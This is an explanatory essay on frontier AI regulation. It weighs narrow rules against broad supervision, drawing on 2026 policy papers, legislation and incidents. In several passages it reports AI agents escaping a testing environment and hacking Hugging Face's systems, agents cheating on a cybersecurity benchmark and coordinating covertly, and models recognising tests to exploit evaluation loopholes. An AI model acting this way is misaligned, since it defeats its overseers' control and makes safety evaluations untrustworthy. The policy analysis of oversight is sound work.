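# Narrow rules or broad supervision for frontier AI: the arguments and the evidence

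## What is the choice between narrow rules and broad supervision?

Frontier AI regulation is the law governments use to try to limit severe harm from the most capable AI systems. It concerns frontier developers, the small group of companies that train models at or near the highest level of capability. A government worried about the national security risks from these companies can regulate them in two main ways. It can write a specific requirement for each danger it knows of and have someone check that the companies comply. Or it can give officials ongoing access to the companies and let them decide what to do as they learn more. Many proposals combine elements of both, but the two approaches differ on who decides that a model is too dangerous to release, and on what information.

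That question was still open in November 2026, when *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar et al., 2026) compared the public positions of five large developers. Anthropic wants a new agency with explicit power to test frontier models and to block a release that carries a significant risk of catastrophe. Google wants developers to certify themselves to an industry-funded, government-supervised body before a release that is a large step up in capability. OpenAI wants to build up the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department unit that tests frontier models, but has not addressed whether CAISI should be able to stop a release. Meta rejects any review before release and instead offers the government partly trained models and technical staff. Microsoft's proposal, made in 2023, is a licence. So the industry has no single preference that a legislator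 could adopt or resist.

### The dangers at issue

Four risks come up again and again.

- **Cyberattack.** AI can help attackers, states among them, to break into computer systems with less skill and effort, and Anthropic has disclosed the use of its Claude models by Chinese state-sponsored groups, an episode that Tech Policy Press revisited in July 2026.
- **Weapons.** A model could help a terrorist group or a hostile state to acquire chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, a possibility that LawAI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a memo on current US law, discusses as a threat to national security.
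- **Theft of model weights.** The weights are the numbers learned in training that make up a model, and whoever copies them can run it, which is why the researcher Paul Christiano told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that laboratories should pause algorithmic progress until they can secure them.
- **Loss of control.** An AI agent, meaning a system that carries out long tasks by itself, may act outside the limits its developer set, and people may fail to notice or to stop it.

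Loss of control was the most speculative item on such lists until the summer of 2026. On July 21, OpenAI announced that two of its models, one of them unreleased, had escaped an internal testing environment, reached the open internet and broken into the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts over a million AI models (Klonick, *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, 2026). OpenAI's researchers had given the models a series of hard cybersecurity problems, and the models tried to get the answers. By late August, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute had also announced serious failures to contain their agents, according to LawAI (2026).

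The list of dangerous capabilities changes over time. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), an early and influential proposal, included highly persuasive, individually targeted disinformation alongside weapons design, cyberattack and the evasion of human control. It also warned that dangerous capabilities can arise unexpectedly. If so, any list will sometimes be out of date, and the choice between narrow rules and broad supervision depends heavily on how often that happens.

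### The terms

A *narrow rule* is a legal requirement that addresses one identified danger and specifies a trigger and a duty. For example, a rule might require a developer that trains a model with more than a given amount of computing power to test, before release, whether the model can help with biological weapons. The duty is often a *mitigation*, a measure that lowers one particular risk, such as restricting who may use a model or guarding its weights better. The government can rely on an *audit*, in which an outside party checks, at set times and within a set scope, whether the developer meets the requirements. Several audit bills and laws of 2025 and 2026 take this approach.

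Advocates sometimes call such rules "narrowly tailored". The phrase comes from US constitutional law, where courts ask whether a law that burdens a protected right, such as free speech, goes further than its purpose requires. In the AI policy debate, it usually just means that a rule is designed for one problem, not necessarily that it would pass the constitutional test.

*Supervision* is oversight by officials who can demand non-public information and use judgement about when and how to act on it. This definition follows Wills's *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, which takes bank supervision as its model. Bank supervisors read internal documents, interview employees at every level and evaluate new products before they reach the market. *Discretion* is the official's legal freedom to choose what to examine and what remedy to impose. *Continuous monitoring* means a steady flow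 of information to the overseer, rather than checks at fixed dates or at a product's release. Wills thinks supervision suits a field where regulators are still learning what the risks are, but *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, the longer article on which the essay is based, recommends it only where no other form of regulation would be adequate.

Supervisors with broad discretion can be too weak to control companies or have too much power over them. The first problem can arise through *regulatory capture*, in which an overseer drifts towards serving the firms it oversees rather than the public. Capture need not involve bribery. Wills describes a weaker form in which supervisors become too deferential, and thinks it is more likely where firms pay far better than the government does. In *Locked Down*, Leicht raises the second problem, accepting that the national security risks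 are very real but arguing that blind trust in the security state would put frontier AI in the hands of intelligence agencies or capricious political appointees.

### One model under two regimes

Suppose a developer finishes training a new model in March and plans to sell access to it in July. In April, its staff start using the model inside the company to write code and run experiments for the next model. In May, an engineer notices that the model sometimes bypasses the restrictions on the computer it runs on when a task is hard.

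Under narrow rules, the law might require the developer to run a specified test for biological weapons risk before release and to store the weights on systems that meet a specified security standard. The company knows in March what it must do. It runs the test in June, files the result and releases the model in July. In the autumn an auditor confirms that the test followed the protocol and that the storage met the standard. If the company had skipped the test, the government could have proved the violation easily, and no official would have had to judge how dangerous the model was. But the engineer's discovery falls outside both rules and the auditor's scope, and the company has no duty to tell anyone about it. The legislature can write a third rule once it hears of the problem, but it may not hear of it for some time.

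Under supervision, the same company has been sending in regular reports since before training began, and a few officials know its staff by name. One of them reads in April that the model is in use internally, asks how the company would notice if it misbehaved, and requests the logs. In May this official learns of the engineer's finding and must judge how to respond. The official might suggest a fix, order one, or delay the July release; the powers Wills has in mind range from informal advice to revoking a licence. The official might also wrongly accept an assurance that the behaviour is a harmless quirk, and if the exchange is confidential, outsiders will have no way to tell. A more nervous official might delay a safe model for months. The company could not have predicted in March which of these responses it would get.

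The example somewhat favors supervision because it involves a danger that nobody had written a rule for. If the danger had instead been that the model gave good advice on growing pathogens, the required test would probably have caught it, with less argument and at lower cost than supervision.

Still, the gap in the example has also appeared in practice. California, New York and Illinois each require frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents". LawAI asked whether the Hugging Face breach triggered any of these laws, and the answer seemed far from clear. Helen Toner, in Fortune (2026), went further and wrote that no current policy on frontier models would have obliged anyone to alert the public or a government body. IAPS's *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* also pointed out that what officials knew of the breach depended on voluntary disclosure. This is good evidence that a reporting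 trigger written in advance can fail to cover a later incident. It is weaker evidence against narrow rules as such, since a legislature could widen the trigger. Klonick also warns that hype about the breach may push regulators towards the wrong fixes.

Supervision as other industries practise it may not escape the difficulty either. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) surveys existing oversight mechanisms and finds that all of them developed around slower technologies, within one country's borders, and around risks that people could describe in advance and mostly undo. Narrow rules suffer most when risks can't be described in advance, but faster technology is just as much a problem for supervisory methods such as a bank examiner's.

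### What "narrow" and "broad" run together

"Narrow" and "broad" can refer to at least three separate choices: coverage, discretion and depth. Coverage is how many risks the regime deals with. Discretion is how much freedom officials have in what they examine and order. Depth is how often the overseer checks on the company and how far inside it looks.

A regime can be narrow in one respect and broad in another. An agency that only protected model weights would have narrow coverage but wide discretion if its inspectors could arrive on any day and order any change they thought fit. A statute that listed forty risks, with a fixed checklist for each, would cover far more but leave officials no discretion. Pielemeier and colleagues describe a mixed proposal, Meta's offer of partly trained models to the government, under which the government would see a good deal, and early, but would not review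 the release.

*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes a fuller mixed design that is hard to classify as narrow or broad. In its final phase, the government assigns one accredited private verifier to each risk domain that the law covers, so each verifier has a narrow brief. The government also examines developers itself. Developers file disclosures every quarter, and after any material change, on how far they have automated their own AI research. If something looks wrong, the government can direct a further examination.

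Separating these kinds of breadth matters because people often treat an objection to one as an objection to all. Regulatory capture is mainly a problem of discretion and of long familiarity between officials and firms. The worry that an agency's remit will grow until it neglects the worst risks is about coverage. Stale information is a problem of depth, which a legislature can address by requiring more frequent reports, without giving any official a new power to command. But more frequent reports help little if an official who sees a danger early can do nothing about it.

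Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, discuss the related question of how specific the legal text should be. A law can require only that frontier systems be safe and secure, or it can require an evaluation for dangerous capabilities according to a named protocol, with many levels of specificity in between. They expect the right level to differ from one requirement to the next and to change over time. A vague requirement usually involves discretion, because somebody has to decide what "safe" means in a given case.

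### Uses, models or companies

Besides how broad a law should be, people disagree about what it should regulate: uses of AI, such as lending or hiring, whoever made the system; models that meet some technical description; or the companies that build them. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, prefers to regulate uses by default, applying existing laws within each sector. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) make the main argument for regulating companies in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*. Dean Ball has since joined OpenAI to build a policy team, according to Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, so he now works for a company that such a law would cover. He also spoke as a sceptic of regulation in an interview with 80,000 Hours, so it would be a mistake to read the paper as a call for heavy regulation.

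Ball and Ramakrishnan argue against regulating uses because the danger can arise earlier, in training. If a model has learned to deceive people, the bank or hospital that uses it can neither detect the fault nor repair it. They add that legislators would have to foresee the harmful uses of a technology whose uses nobody can list, and that use-based laws burden many people. Their example is HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill on AI in decisions about services and jobs. It defined "decision" so loosely that a firm posting a vacancy on social media might have had to write an impact assessment of the algorithm that chose who saw it. However, that bill was about discrimination, and a use-based law confined to, say, DNA synthesis would burden far fewer people.

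One argument against regulating models is that the threshold for deciding which ones a law covers can become outdated. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024, applied to models that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train. Laws normally use rough proxies, as this one did for danger, but the proxy soon became less reliable. That same month, OpenAI introduced its o1 models, which owed much of their strength to reinforcement learning and to the computing power they use while answering a question. The small version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, although its training almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold.

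Counting the operations is also hard. A law would have to say whether the total includes the computing power used to generate synthetic training data, or a training run that failed and was restarted. It would also have to say whether a second model counts if it falls below the threshold only because the developer used a more efficient design discovered by the first. A legislature could settle each of these questions, but different states might settle them differently, and companies would have reason to arrange their accounts to stay under the threshold. Toner and Fist anticipated this in 2023 and compared it to people splitting bank transactions to stay under the $10,000 reporting limit. A trigger based directly on dangerous behaviour would avoid the counting but create a worse problem, because a developer could stay outside the law by remaining ignorant of its model's faults.

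Some risks come from a company's conduct rather than from any one model. The company may fail to protect an algorithmic secret, hire a saboteur, or quietly disband the internal committee responsible for preventing such failures.

Ball and Ramakrishnan therefore suggest that the law should apply to any company that spends more than, for illustration, $1 billion a year on research and development of general-purpose AI. AI developers seem to them more like banks than drug makers. A drug seldom becomes more dangerous because of something its maker does after shipping it, so it makes sense to approve the product. The law regulates the bank itself because a bank's products can become risky overnight if its internal processes fail. A covered AI company might have to regularly disclose what new capabilities or dangerous tendencies it has found in any of its systems, and nobody would need to define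 what counts as a "new model".

They consider two objections. The first is that a company might split its spending among subsidiaries to stay below the threshold, but banking and labour law already have tests for common control, and there are so few firms at the frontier that such a split would be easy to notice. The second, more serious objection is that dangerous capabilities may spread to cheap models from small developers, whom a spending threshold leaves out. They admit they have no very good answer to this, and it could be the most important case for biological weapons.

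The events of 2026 help their argument on loss of control. MacCarthy and Beier (2026) observe in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* that the summer's incidents happened during research and testing, with models the public could not yet use. A law that applies only once a model is released or used would have come too late.

Regulation of the company can be narrow or broad, and the paper deliberately leaves that choice open. The options range from simple disclosure duties to the licences and constant inspection that nuclear plants face. Companies that meet the same $1 billion trigger could be subject to one narrow rule about storing weights, or to a resident team of supervisors.

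After Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, a congressional subcommittee chair, a Government Accountability Office official and a representative of the largest banks all criticised its supervisors (Tarullo, 2026). Some people conclude from such failures that officials should watch more closely and act sooner. Others conclude that officials missed the danger despite having inside access and wide discretion, and that the law should rely instead on requirements that an outsider can check.

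## When does a fixed rule work better than an official's judgement?

Lawyers and economists argued about this choice long before it came up for AI. They usually contrast a *rule*, such as a speed limit of 70 miles per hour, with a *standard*, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed. Under the rule, the legislature decides what counts as too fast before anyone drives. Under the standard, a judge or an official decides it later, case by case. (Engineers use "standard" for a detailed technical specification, which is closer to what lawyers call a rule.)

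### The costs of writing and applying the law

In the best-known economic treatment, *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) treats the choice largely as a question of when to pay for working out what the law should require. A rule costs more to write because the legislature has to study the problem in advance, including situations that may never arise. A standard costs less to write but more to apply, because companies need advice on what it probably means and whoever enforces it has to study the facts anew in each case.

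How often a rule will be applied therefore matters a lot. Suppose a rule costs W more to write than a standard but saves S each time somebody applies it. The rule is cheaper overall after n cases if nS is greater than W. With invented figures of $9 million for W and $1 million for S, the rule is cheaper from the tenth case.

Only similar cases count towards n, since a rule written for one situation doesn't help decide cases in a different one. Cases that arise after the rule has gone out of date don't count either. This limits the value of the model thresholds that *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) criticises for going out of date quickly.

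Whether Kaplow's reasoning favours a rule or an official's judgement for frontier AI depends on what we count as a case, and the answer can differ within a single company. Every developer has to store its model weights securely every day, and the problem looks much the same from one company to the next, which favours a rule. Deciding whether a new model is too dangerous to release favours an official's judgement, because there are only a handful of developers, each releases only a few major models a year, and the decision differs each time.

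Kaplow also argues that people are more likely to obey the law if they can easily find out what it requires. A standard guides companies poorly if its content is settled only after they act. Supervision partly avoids this problem, because a supervisor can answer a company's questions before it acts. Courts, however, publish their decisions, and enough decisions turn a vague standard into something like a rule. Supervisors who work in confidence leave no precedents for other companies to read, so those companies lose some of this benefit.

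*General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 2012) distinguishes how precise a law is from when its content is decided, two things that people often confuse. Both rules and officials' judgements can be crude or elaborate. Computing thresholds are crude rules, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) calls a threshold a "simple decision rule". Their crudeness is therefore a weak argument against rules in general, though a more elaborate threshold would take more work to write and might go out of date just as fast.

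### Gaming, mistakes and legal certainty

Companies also game rules. Volkswagen's diesel cars are the standard example. Their software recognised the official emissions test and cut pollution while the test lasted. With AI, something similar can happen without anyone at the company intending it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. A developer could then run the legally required test in good faith and learn little about how the model will behave after release.

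Secrecy is one possible remedy, but it can favour large companies. The Trump administration finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It later refused to give key documents to a nonprofit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that the big companies had read the framework but most open-source developers had not. This is close to the worst combination, because the best-resourced companies could still prepare for the tests while smaller ones could not find out what the government expected. It would make more sense to publish the duty and hide only the test questions, as examination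 boards do.

Companies can game an official's judgement as well. A company knows much better than the official how much a safety measure would cost, and if the official will consider the cost, the company has a reason to exaggerate it. A fixed rule gives companies less opportunity to influence decisions this way.

A fixed rule catches some harmless conduct and misses some dangerous conduct, but it applies to everyone in the same way, and outsiders can see where it fails. An official's mistakes are harder to predict, and similar companies may get different treatment. Schuett and colleagues list bias and arbitrariness among the risks of vague requirements, but they also note that the same flexibility lets officials treat a company with a good record more lightly.

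Rules give more legal certainty, which helps companies plan and limits what a hostile official can do to them. Not every part of a regime needs that certainty, though. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* calls for a clearly defined procedure for restricting or pausing a deployment in the most serious cases, including where a system poses "substantial risks to public safety". Someone would still have to judge which risks are substantial, but the company would at least know who decides and how.

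### Seven assumptions about frontier AI

Schuett and colleagues apply these considerations to frontier AI. They recommend starting with high-level principles, such as a duty to reduce risk to an acceptable level, under close oversight, and moving towards specific rules later. Their advice rests on seven assumptions (A to G), and they accept that relying more on rules might be better if any of these is wrong. They wrote in 2024, so the following two years offer a partial test.

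Assumption A is that the risks are poorly understood and rapidly evolving. It would be false if new incidents mostly fell under existing requirements. The evidence since then supports it fairly strongly. SB 1047's threshold relied on the outdated belief that larger initial training runs were the main source of new capabilities, and *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) found that nearly every major regulation in force or in draft did the same. The escapes of summer 2026 are further evidence. *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents were communicating and collaborating before the attack on Hugging Face. No law clearly covered the case, though it was only partly a surprise, since loss of control was already on researchers' lists of risks.

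According to assumption B, many safety practices are still immature, so a legislature that prescribed them now might prescribe the wrong ones. The assumption would not hold for any practice that experts already agree on and know to work. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, but Bengio and colleagues found no established way to validate, before release, a developer's decision that a risk is acceptable. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a statement by AI researchers from many countries, agrees that risk management research still needs critical progress. But its contributors also worry that some incidents will continue even though established technical practices could prevent them, and they refer to a companion report on managing the risks of agents. If they are right, assumption B is too broad, and some requirements for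 containing agents may be ready to become rules while tests for subtler dangers are not.

Assumption C is that developers are best placed to invent better safety practices. They employ many of the leading researchers, pay them well and can give them unrestricted access to models. A rule that fixed the method would remove much of their reason to look for a better one. The assumption would be false if universities or government institutes could do comparable work. Little evidence from 2025 or 2026 settles this. Bengio and colleagues observe that limited access hampers outside teams who probe models for faults, but that these teams can also find things insiders miss. This suggests the developers' advantage comes partly from controlling access, which a law could change.

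Assumption D, that developers' incentives differ from the public interest, is unsurprising. It would be false if liability or customers made companies bear the full cost of the harm they risk. There is some movement in this direction, since the Singapore Consensus describes safety and risk as a leading bottleneck to AI adoption. But customers mainly pay for safety that protects them, and a pandemic or a stolen model would mostly hurt other people.

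*Anthropic slows its next AI as calls to pace AI converge* (Linford, 2026) reports that in late 2026 Anthropic delayed the initial training of its next frontier model by six weeks. It also asked Congress to consider a wait of 60 to 90 days before much more capable models help to improve their successors. So a company will sometimes slow down voluntarily, but the request to Congress is what one would expect if slowing down alone put it at a disadvantage against competitors. D does little to decide between rules and principles, as Schuett and colleagues admit. A company that cuts corners will interpret a vague principle in its own favour and look for loopholes in a precise rule, so it needs watching under either approach.

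Assumption E, that regulators have limited expertise and limited access to information, has changed the most, at least on access. A US government order now asks companies to share previews of powerful models before release, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI also limited GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" at the government's request, to allow time to assess its capabilities before the public launch on July 9. In Europe, the AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to report serious incidents. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues that this duty helps protect against dangers regulators don't know to ask about, but warns that whether it works depends on how "serious incident" is defined.

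Bullock (2026), a researcher at the same institute, reports that the UK's AI Security Institute has ten times the funding of its US counterpart. A country's regulators may therefore have much more or much less expertise than the assumption implies.

Schuett and colleagues argue that developers should choose their own safety measures because regulators know too little to choose them. But officials who know too little to write a good rule may also know too little to recognise when a developer's measures are inadequate, which is a reason to doubt supervision too. The paper addresses this with assumption F, that regulators are better placed to assess a company's practices than to set detailed rules. For example, a developer might submit a *safety case*, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that its system is safe enough. An official would then only have to find the flaws in it, with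 help from independent experts if necessary.

F seems to be the weakest of the seven. It would be false if checking the argument took about as much knowledge as making it, or if the evidence was unreliable. Test results can be unreliable: if a model behaves well because it has recognised the test, the results will mislead even an official who reads them carefully. Bengio and colleagues also caution that a failure to find risks does not mean the risks are low. Bad tests also weaken rules that rely on testing, so they give little reason to prefer rules. But officials may need to look at logs, staff and internal use as well as what the developer submits.

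The last assumption, G, is that frontier developers can handle regulatory uncertainty because they are few and rich. This remains plausible for the largest companies, and a law that covers only big spenders would make it true almost by definition. It would be false for a regime that reached small or open-source developers, as the unpublished White House framework illustrates. Money also gives a company little protection against an official who acts unfairly, because even good lawyers can't tell it what an unpredictable official will decide.

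### The path from principles to rules

Schuett and colleagues recommend that legislators initially mandate broad principles, give regulators and independent third parties enough access and power to oversee compliance, and urgently build up the regulators' expertise. They suggest that some regulators might work permanently in developers' offices. More of the requirements should become specific as good practices emerge and officials learn.

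A few requirements could already be specific, such as the categories of information that developers must report about their models. Schuett and colleagues would keep requirements for auditing training data abstract for now, because nobody understands all the ways data could make a model dangerous. They would avoid too much detail even in voluntary technical standards.

US nuclear regulation moved in the opposite direction. It began with detailed rules, which proved burdensome and did not prevent the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. From the 1990s the regulator shifted towards broader principles. Schuett and colleagues explain the difference by noting that early nuclear regulators knew more than industry, because the US military had developed the technology first, whereas AI companies now know more than regulators. This explanation is reasonable, but the history should still make us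 less confident that mature regimes end up with detailed rules.

The plan calls for rules to follow as knowledge improves, but it sets no date or event that would force the change. Officials may like their discretion and large companies may like their access to officials, so the temporary arrangement could last.

Bullock, describing joint work with Christoph Winter, proposes a more cautious start, which they call "radical optionality". Governments would first acquire information and talented staff, through reporting duties, whistleblower protections and better hiring, and would avoid heavy regulation until the need was clearer. Like Schuett and colleagues, they value learning highly before committing to details, but they would postpone a larger share of the government's power to give orders. Bullock concedes that a libertarian might expect a government with new capacity to find excuses to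 use it, and offers no guarantee against this. Someone who thinks a catastrophe could come soon might object instead that the government would decide to use its capacity too late.

### An invented example

A small calculation with invented numbers illustrates how much unforeseen dangers matter. Suppose that without regulation the expected harm from frontier AI is 100, measured in the same unit as costs, and that a share u of this harm comes from dangers nobody foresaw.

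In this example, total harm is 100 and u is the share of it that was unforeseen. A rule removes 80% of the foreseen harm and none of the rest. It costs 2 to run, so its net benefit is 80(1 − u) − 2. A supervisor removes 50% of all harm, but costs 10 to run and does another 10 of damage through mistaken interventions. Its net benefit is 50 − 10 − 10 = 30, whatever the value of u. A weak supervisor that costs as much and does as much damage removes only 30% of all harm, for a net benefit of 10.

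| Share of harm from unforeseen dangers (u) | Rule | Supervisor | Weak supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78 | 30 | 10 |
| 0.25 | 58 | 30 | 10 |
| 0.6 | 30 | 30 | 10 |
| 0.85 | 10 | 30 | 10 |
| 1 | −2 | 30 | 10 |

The rule does nothing about unforeseen dangers, but the ordinary supervisor does better only when those dangers make up more than 60% of the harm (the two tie at u = 0.6). With the weak supervisor, the tie moves to u = 0.85. People who agree about how surprising AI will be may therefore disagree about supervision only because they disagree about how competent the officials would be.

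Other changes favour supervision. If companies game the rule so that it removes only 50% of foreseen harm, the tie with the ordinary supervisor falls to u = 0.36. Higher stakes also favour supervision, provided that its costs stay the same. With an expected harm of 1,000, the tie comes at about u = 0.4, because the 20 spent on supervision and its mistakes hardly matters. But this result depends a good deal on costs staying the same, and a supervisor powerful enough to prevent ten times the harm could probably also make much more damaging mistakes.

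There is no good measurement of u, and it is hard to define. Researchers had foreseen the general kind of danger that the Hugging Face breach represents, but this calculation depends on whether a rule would have covered it. Defined that way, u includes every danger that experts have described and legislators have not yet dealt with, so it depends on the speed of legislatures as well as on the technology. The supervisor's 50% is also a guess, although the measured effects of inspections in other industries can suggest whether it is far off.

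The calculation treats the two approaches as alternatives, but a government could use both. If the supervisor removed half of whatever harm the rule left, then at u = 0.6 using both would have a net benefit of 44, compared with 30 for either alone. With no unforeseen dangers, the rule alone would still do better than the combination, with a net benefit of 78 compared with 68. These figures slightly overstate the benefit of the combination, because the harm left over after a good rule is probably harder than average to prevent.

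It also leaves out deterrence, because it treats the harm as fixed until a rule or a supervisor removes some of it, but companies change their behaviour in advance. A clear rule with a penalty that a court can easily impose may deter breaches that no auditor would have found, and a supervisor who might ask about anything could deter carelessness that no rule covers. Either could also make a company less careful if its managers took a passed audit or an official's silence as proof of safety.

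Finally, a simple sum of the harms doesn't account for whether each can be undone. A government that delays a safe model by mistake can end most of the loss by lifting the delay, but it can't call back stolen weights or a pathogen that has started to spread. This gives some reason to tolerate more mistaken interventions than the sum would allow, at least for the worst dangers. It also weakens the usual reply about unforeseen dangers, that legislators can write a new rule after the first accident, because a new rule only helps if society can recover from that accident.

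## Can each national security risk be handled by its own mitigation?

If most of the expected harm comes from dangers that people can already name, there is a strong argument for a legislature to deal with them one at a time. The list of severe dangers is short, and the remedies have little in common. Protecting model weights from spies takes security engineers, while keeping a model from helping someone develop a pathogen takes biologists. A single agency with a general mandate would need both kinds of expertise. Separate rules let a government use the agencies that already know each field and leave the rest of AI development alone.

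CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, recommends targeted measures for the near term, since comprehensive legislation may be years away. The government would share intelligence about hackers with developers, test models against classified data and help to develop best practices. These measures would build on the companies' own safety frameworks, which cover only risks of severe harm. Egan, Michaels and Withers, in *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, also warn against blunt regulation, but they think officials can aim their measures better if they know what the models can do. They therefore want the White House to plan for mandatory information-sharing and testing in case voluntary arrangements fail. This is an awkward concession for the narrow approach, because it means that somebody must examine the models fairly broadly before anyone can write targeted rules.

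### From danger to proof

For each of four risks, the table gives a plausible trigger and mitigation, and a way for the developer to prove compliance. The last column is a judgement about whether experts today have a test they would accept.

| Risk | Trigger | Mitigation | Proof of compliance | Accepted test today? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | The model can find and exploit serious software flaws | Access for vetted users only; blocking of misuse; faster repair of software | Test scores; outsiders' attempts to get round the blocks | Partly for the skill; no agreed pass mark for the blocks |
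| Biological weapons | The model gives substantial help with a dangerous pathogen | Refusals and filters; screening of DNA orders | Tests using expert and classified knowledge; trial orders to DNA suppliers | Fairly good for the model's knowledge; weak for its effect in the real world |
| Weight theft | The company holds the weights of a highly capable model | Security standards; limits on staff access | Inspections; simulated break-ins | Yes for ordinary security; no for defence against a state |
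| Loss of control | The company runs agents that could act on real computer systems | Isolation during tests; monitoring; a way to stop the agents | Logs; incident reports; attempts to evade the monitoring | No |

For *cyberattack*, developers can measure a model's skill with large sets of test problems, but the scores can be misleading. One set, ExploitGym, has 898 problems, and OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them before July 2026, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Most of the agents in the Hugging Face incident got their answers by cheating, and OpenAI's scoring program did not check how they had found them. A legal trigger based on the score would have counted this as honest success, although the cheating itself took some hacking. The mitigation is even less settled, because nobody has agreed how well a model must resist attempts to persuade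 it to ignore its restrictions, and CSET warns that a required level of resistance may prove infeasible. Restrictions also hinder defenders, who use the same skills to find and repair flaws.

The chain for *biological weapons* is stronger. CAISI and the national laboratories use classified datasets to assess what models know about chemical and biological weapons, and the US nuclear security agency evaluates Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks. Companies could not easily run such tests alone. But these tests measure what a model can tell someone, and they provide much less evidence about whether that person would succeed in a laboratory.

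Screening DNA orders binds the companies that make DNA rather than those that make AI. Koonin (2026), in *Regulating AI Development*, a Hoover Institution working paper, treats it as a template for narrow rules in general, because dangerous sequences have few good uses and buyers have to go through a supplier who can check the order. Screening also works whichever AI model the buyer used, so it partly addresses the problem that Ball and Ramakrishnan could not solve, of dangerous capabilities spreading to cheap models from small developers. But Koonin warns that AI can help to design new sequences that the screening databases might not recognise, so screening could become less effective as AI improves. He also notes that leading AI executives have signed a letter calling for stricter regulation of DNA sequences, and that the letter does not address whether biosecurity rules should apply to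 AI companies.

Rules to prevent *weight theft* can draw on a good deal of experience from other industries. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a RAND study, examined seven US regimes that make companies adopt security standards, in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. It found that such a regime needs a capable body in charge, clear security requirements, a way to verify compliance and a way to enforce it. Where one of these was weak, fewer companies complied fully and security gaps were more frequent.

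Mitch and colleagues then compared four options for AI. Congress could impose security standards on all high-risk developers, the government could make good security a condition of selling to federal agencies, the industry could run its own certification scheme, or companies could regulate themselves with help from the government. They rate only the first option high for both security and compliance, and they expect it to cost the industry the most. These ratings are informed judgements rather than measurements, based on the reasoning that a scheme can't require very much of companies that are free to leave it.

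That first option includes in-person inspections, quarterly risk reports, attempts by government hackers to break in, and the power to suspend a company's operations. Taking even one risk seriously may therefore require much of what people dislike about supervision.

CSET thinks that even developing the option to protect some weights against state hackers could take years, because it is hard to protect a model while large numbers of untrusted people are using it. A law that required this protection immediately would in practice force companies to shut down their services. A legislature could instead require good ordinary security now and raise the standard later.

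The chain for *loss of control* is the weakest. In September 2026, OpenAI said it did not think the industry had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused the company that same month of releasing new models without the loss-of-control risk assessments it had committed to publish. An auditor can easily check whether a company has published an assessment, but at present no one could certify with much confidence that the assessment is correct.

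### If-then commitments

In an *if-then commitment*, a developer chooses the mitigation before anyone has built the dangerous model. The developer promises that if a model turns out to have a certain capability, it will hold the model back until a certain safeguard is in place. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework are voluntary documents that take roughly this approach. OpenAI's covers cybersecurity, biological and chemical capabilities, and AI that improves itself.

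Tying each safeguard to a specific capability appeals to people who disagree about how soon AI will become dangerous. Those who expect a capability never to arrive lose little by agreeing to a safeguard for it, while those who expect it next year get a binding promise. The safeguard also burdens only developers whose models have reached the capability threshold.

The main difficulty is that a safeguard may take longer to build than the warning a developer gets. Suppose a developer has promised to protect its model against state hackers if it crosses a certain threshold, and learns in January that the model it plans to release in July will cross it. If that protection takes three years to build, the company must either delay the release or break its promise. Egan and colleagues argue more generally that effective mitigations take time to develop, so a government that waits for full evidence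 may be too late for many of the risks. An earlier threshold could require companies only to begin work on the safeguard. They would then sometimes pay for protection against capabilities that never arrive, which seems reasonable for the worst risks.

Competition is the other difficulty. CSET expects companies to face pressure to release models that cross their own thresholds when rivals, including Chinese ones, may release something similar anyway. A law could remove that choice for domestic companies, and CSET suggests CAISI should at least publish authoritative guidance on which risks are intolerable.

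Legislators may still find it hard to specify what mitigation a rule should require. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, defines acceptable mitigation as whatever ensures that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its level of catastrophic risk. Two reasonable officials could apply this test to the same model and disagree, so a bill that targets catastrophic risks can still leave the most important decision to someone's discretion.

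### Resilience and the regulation of use

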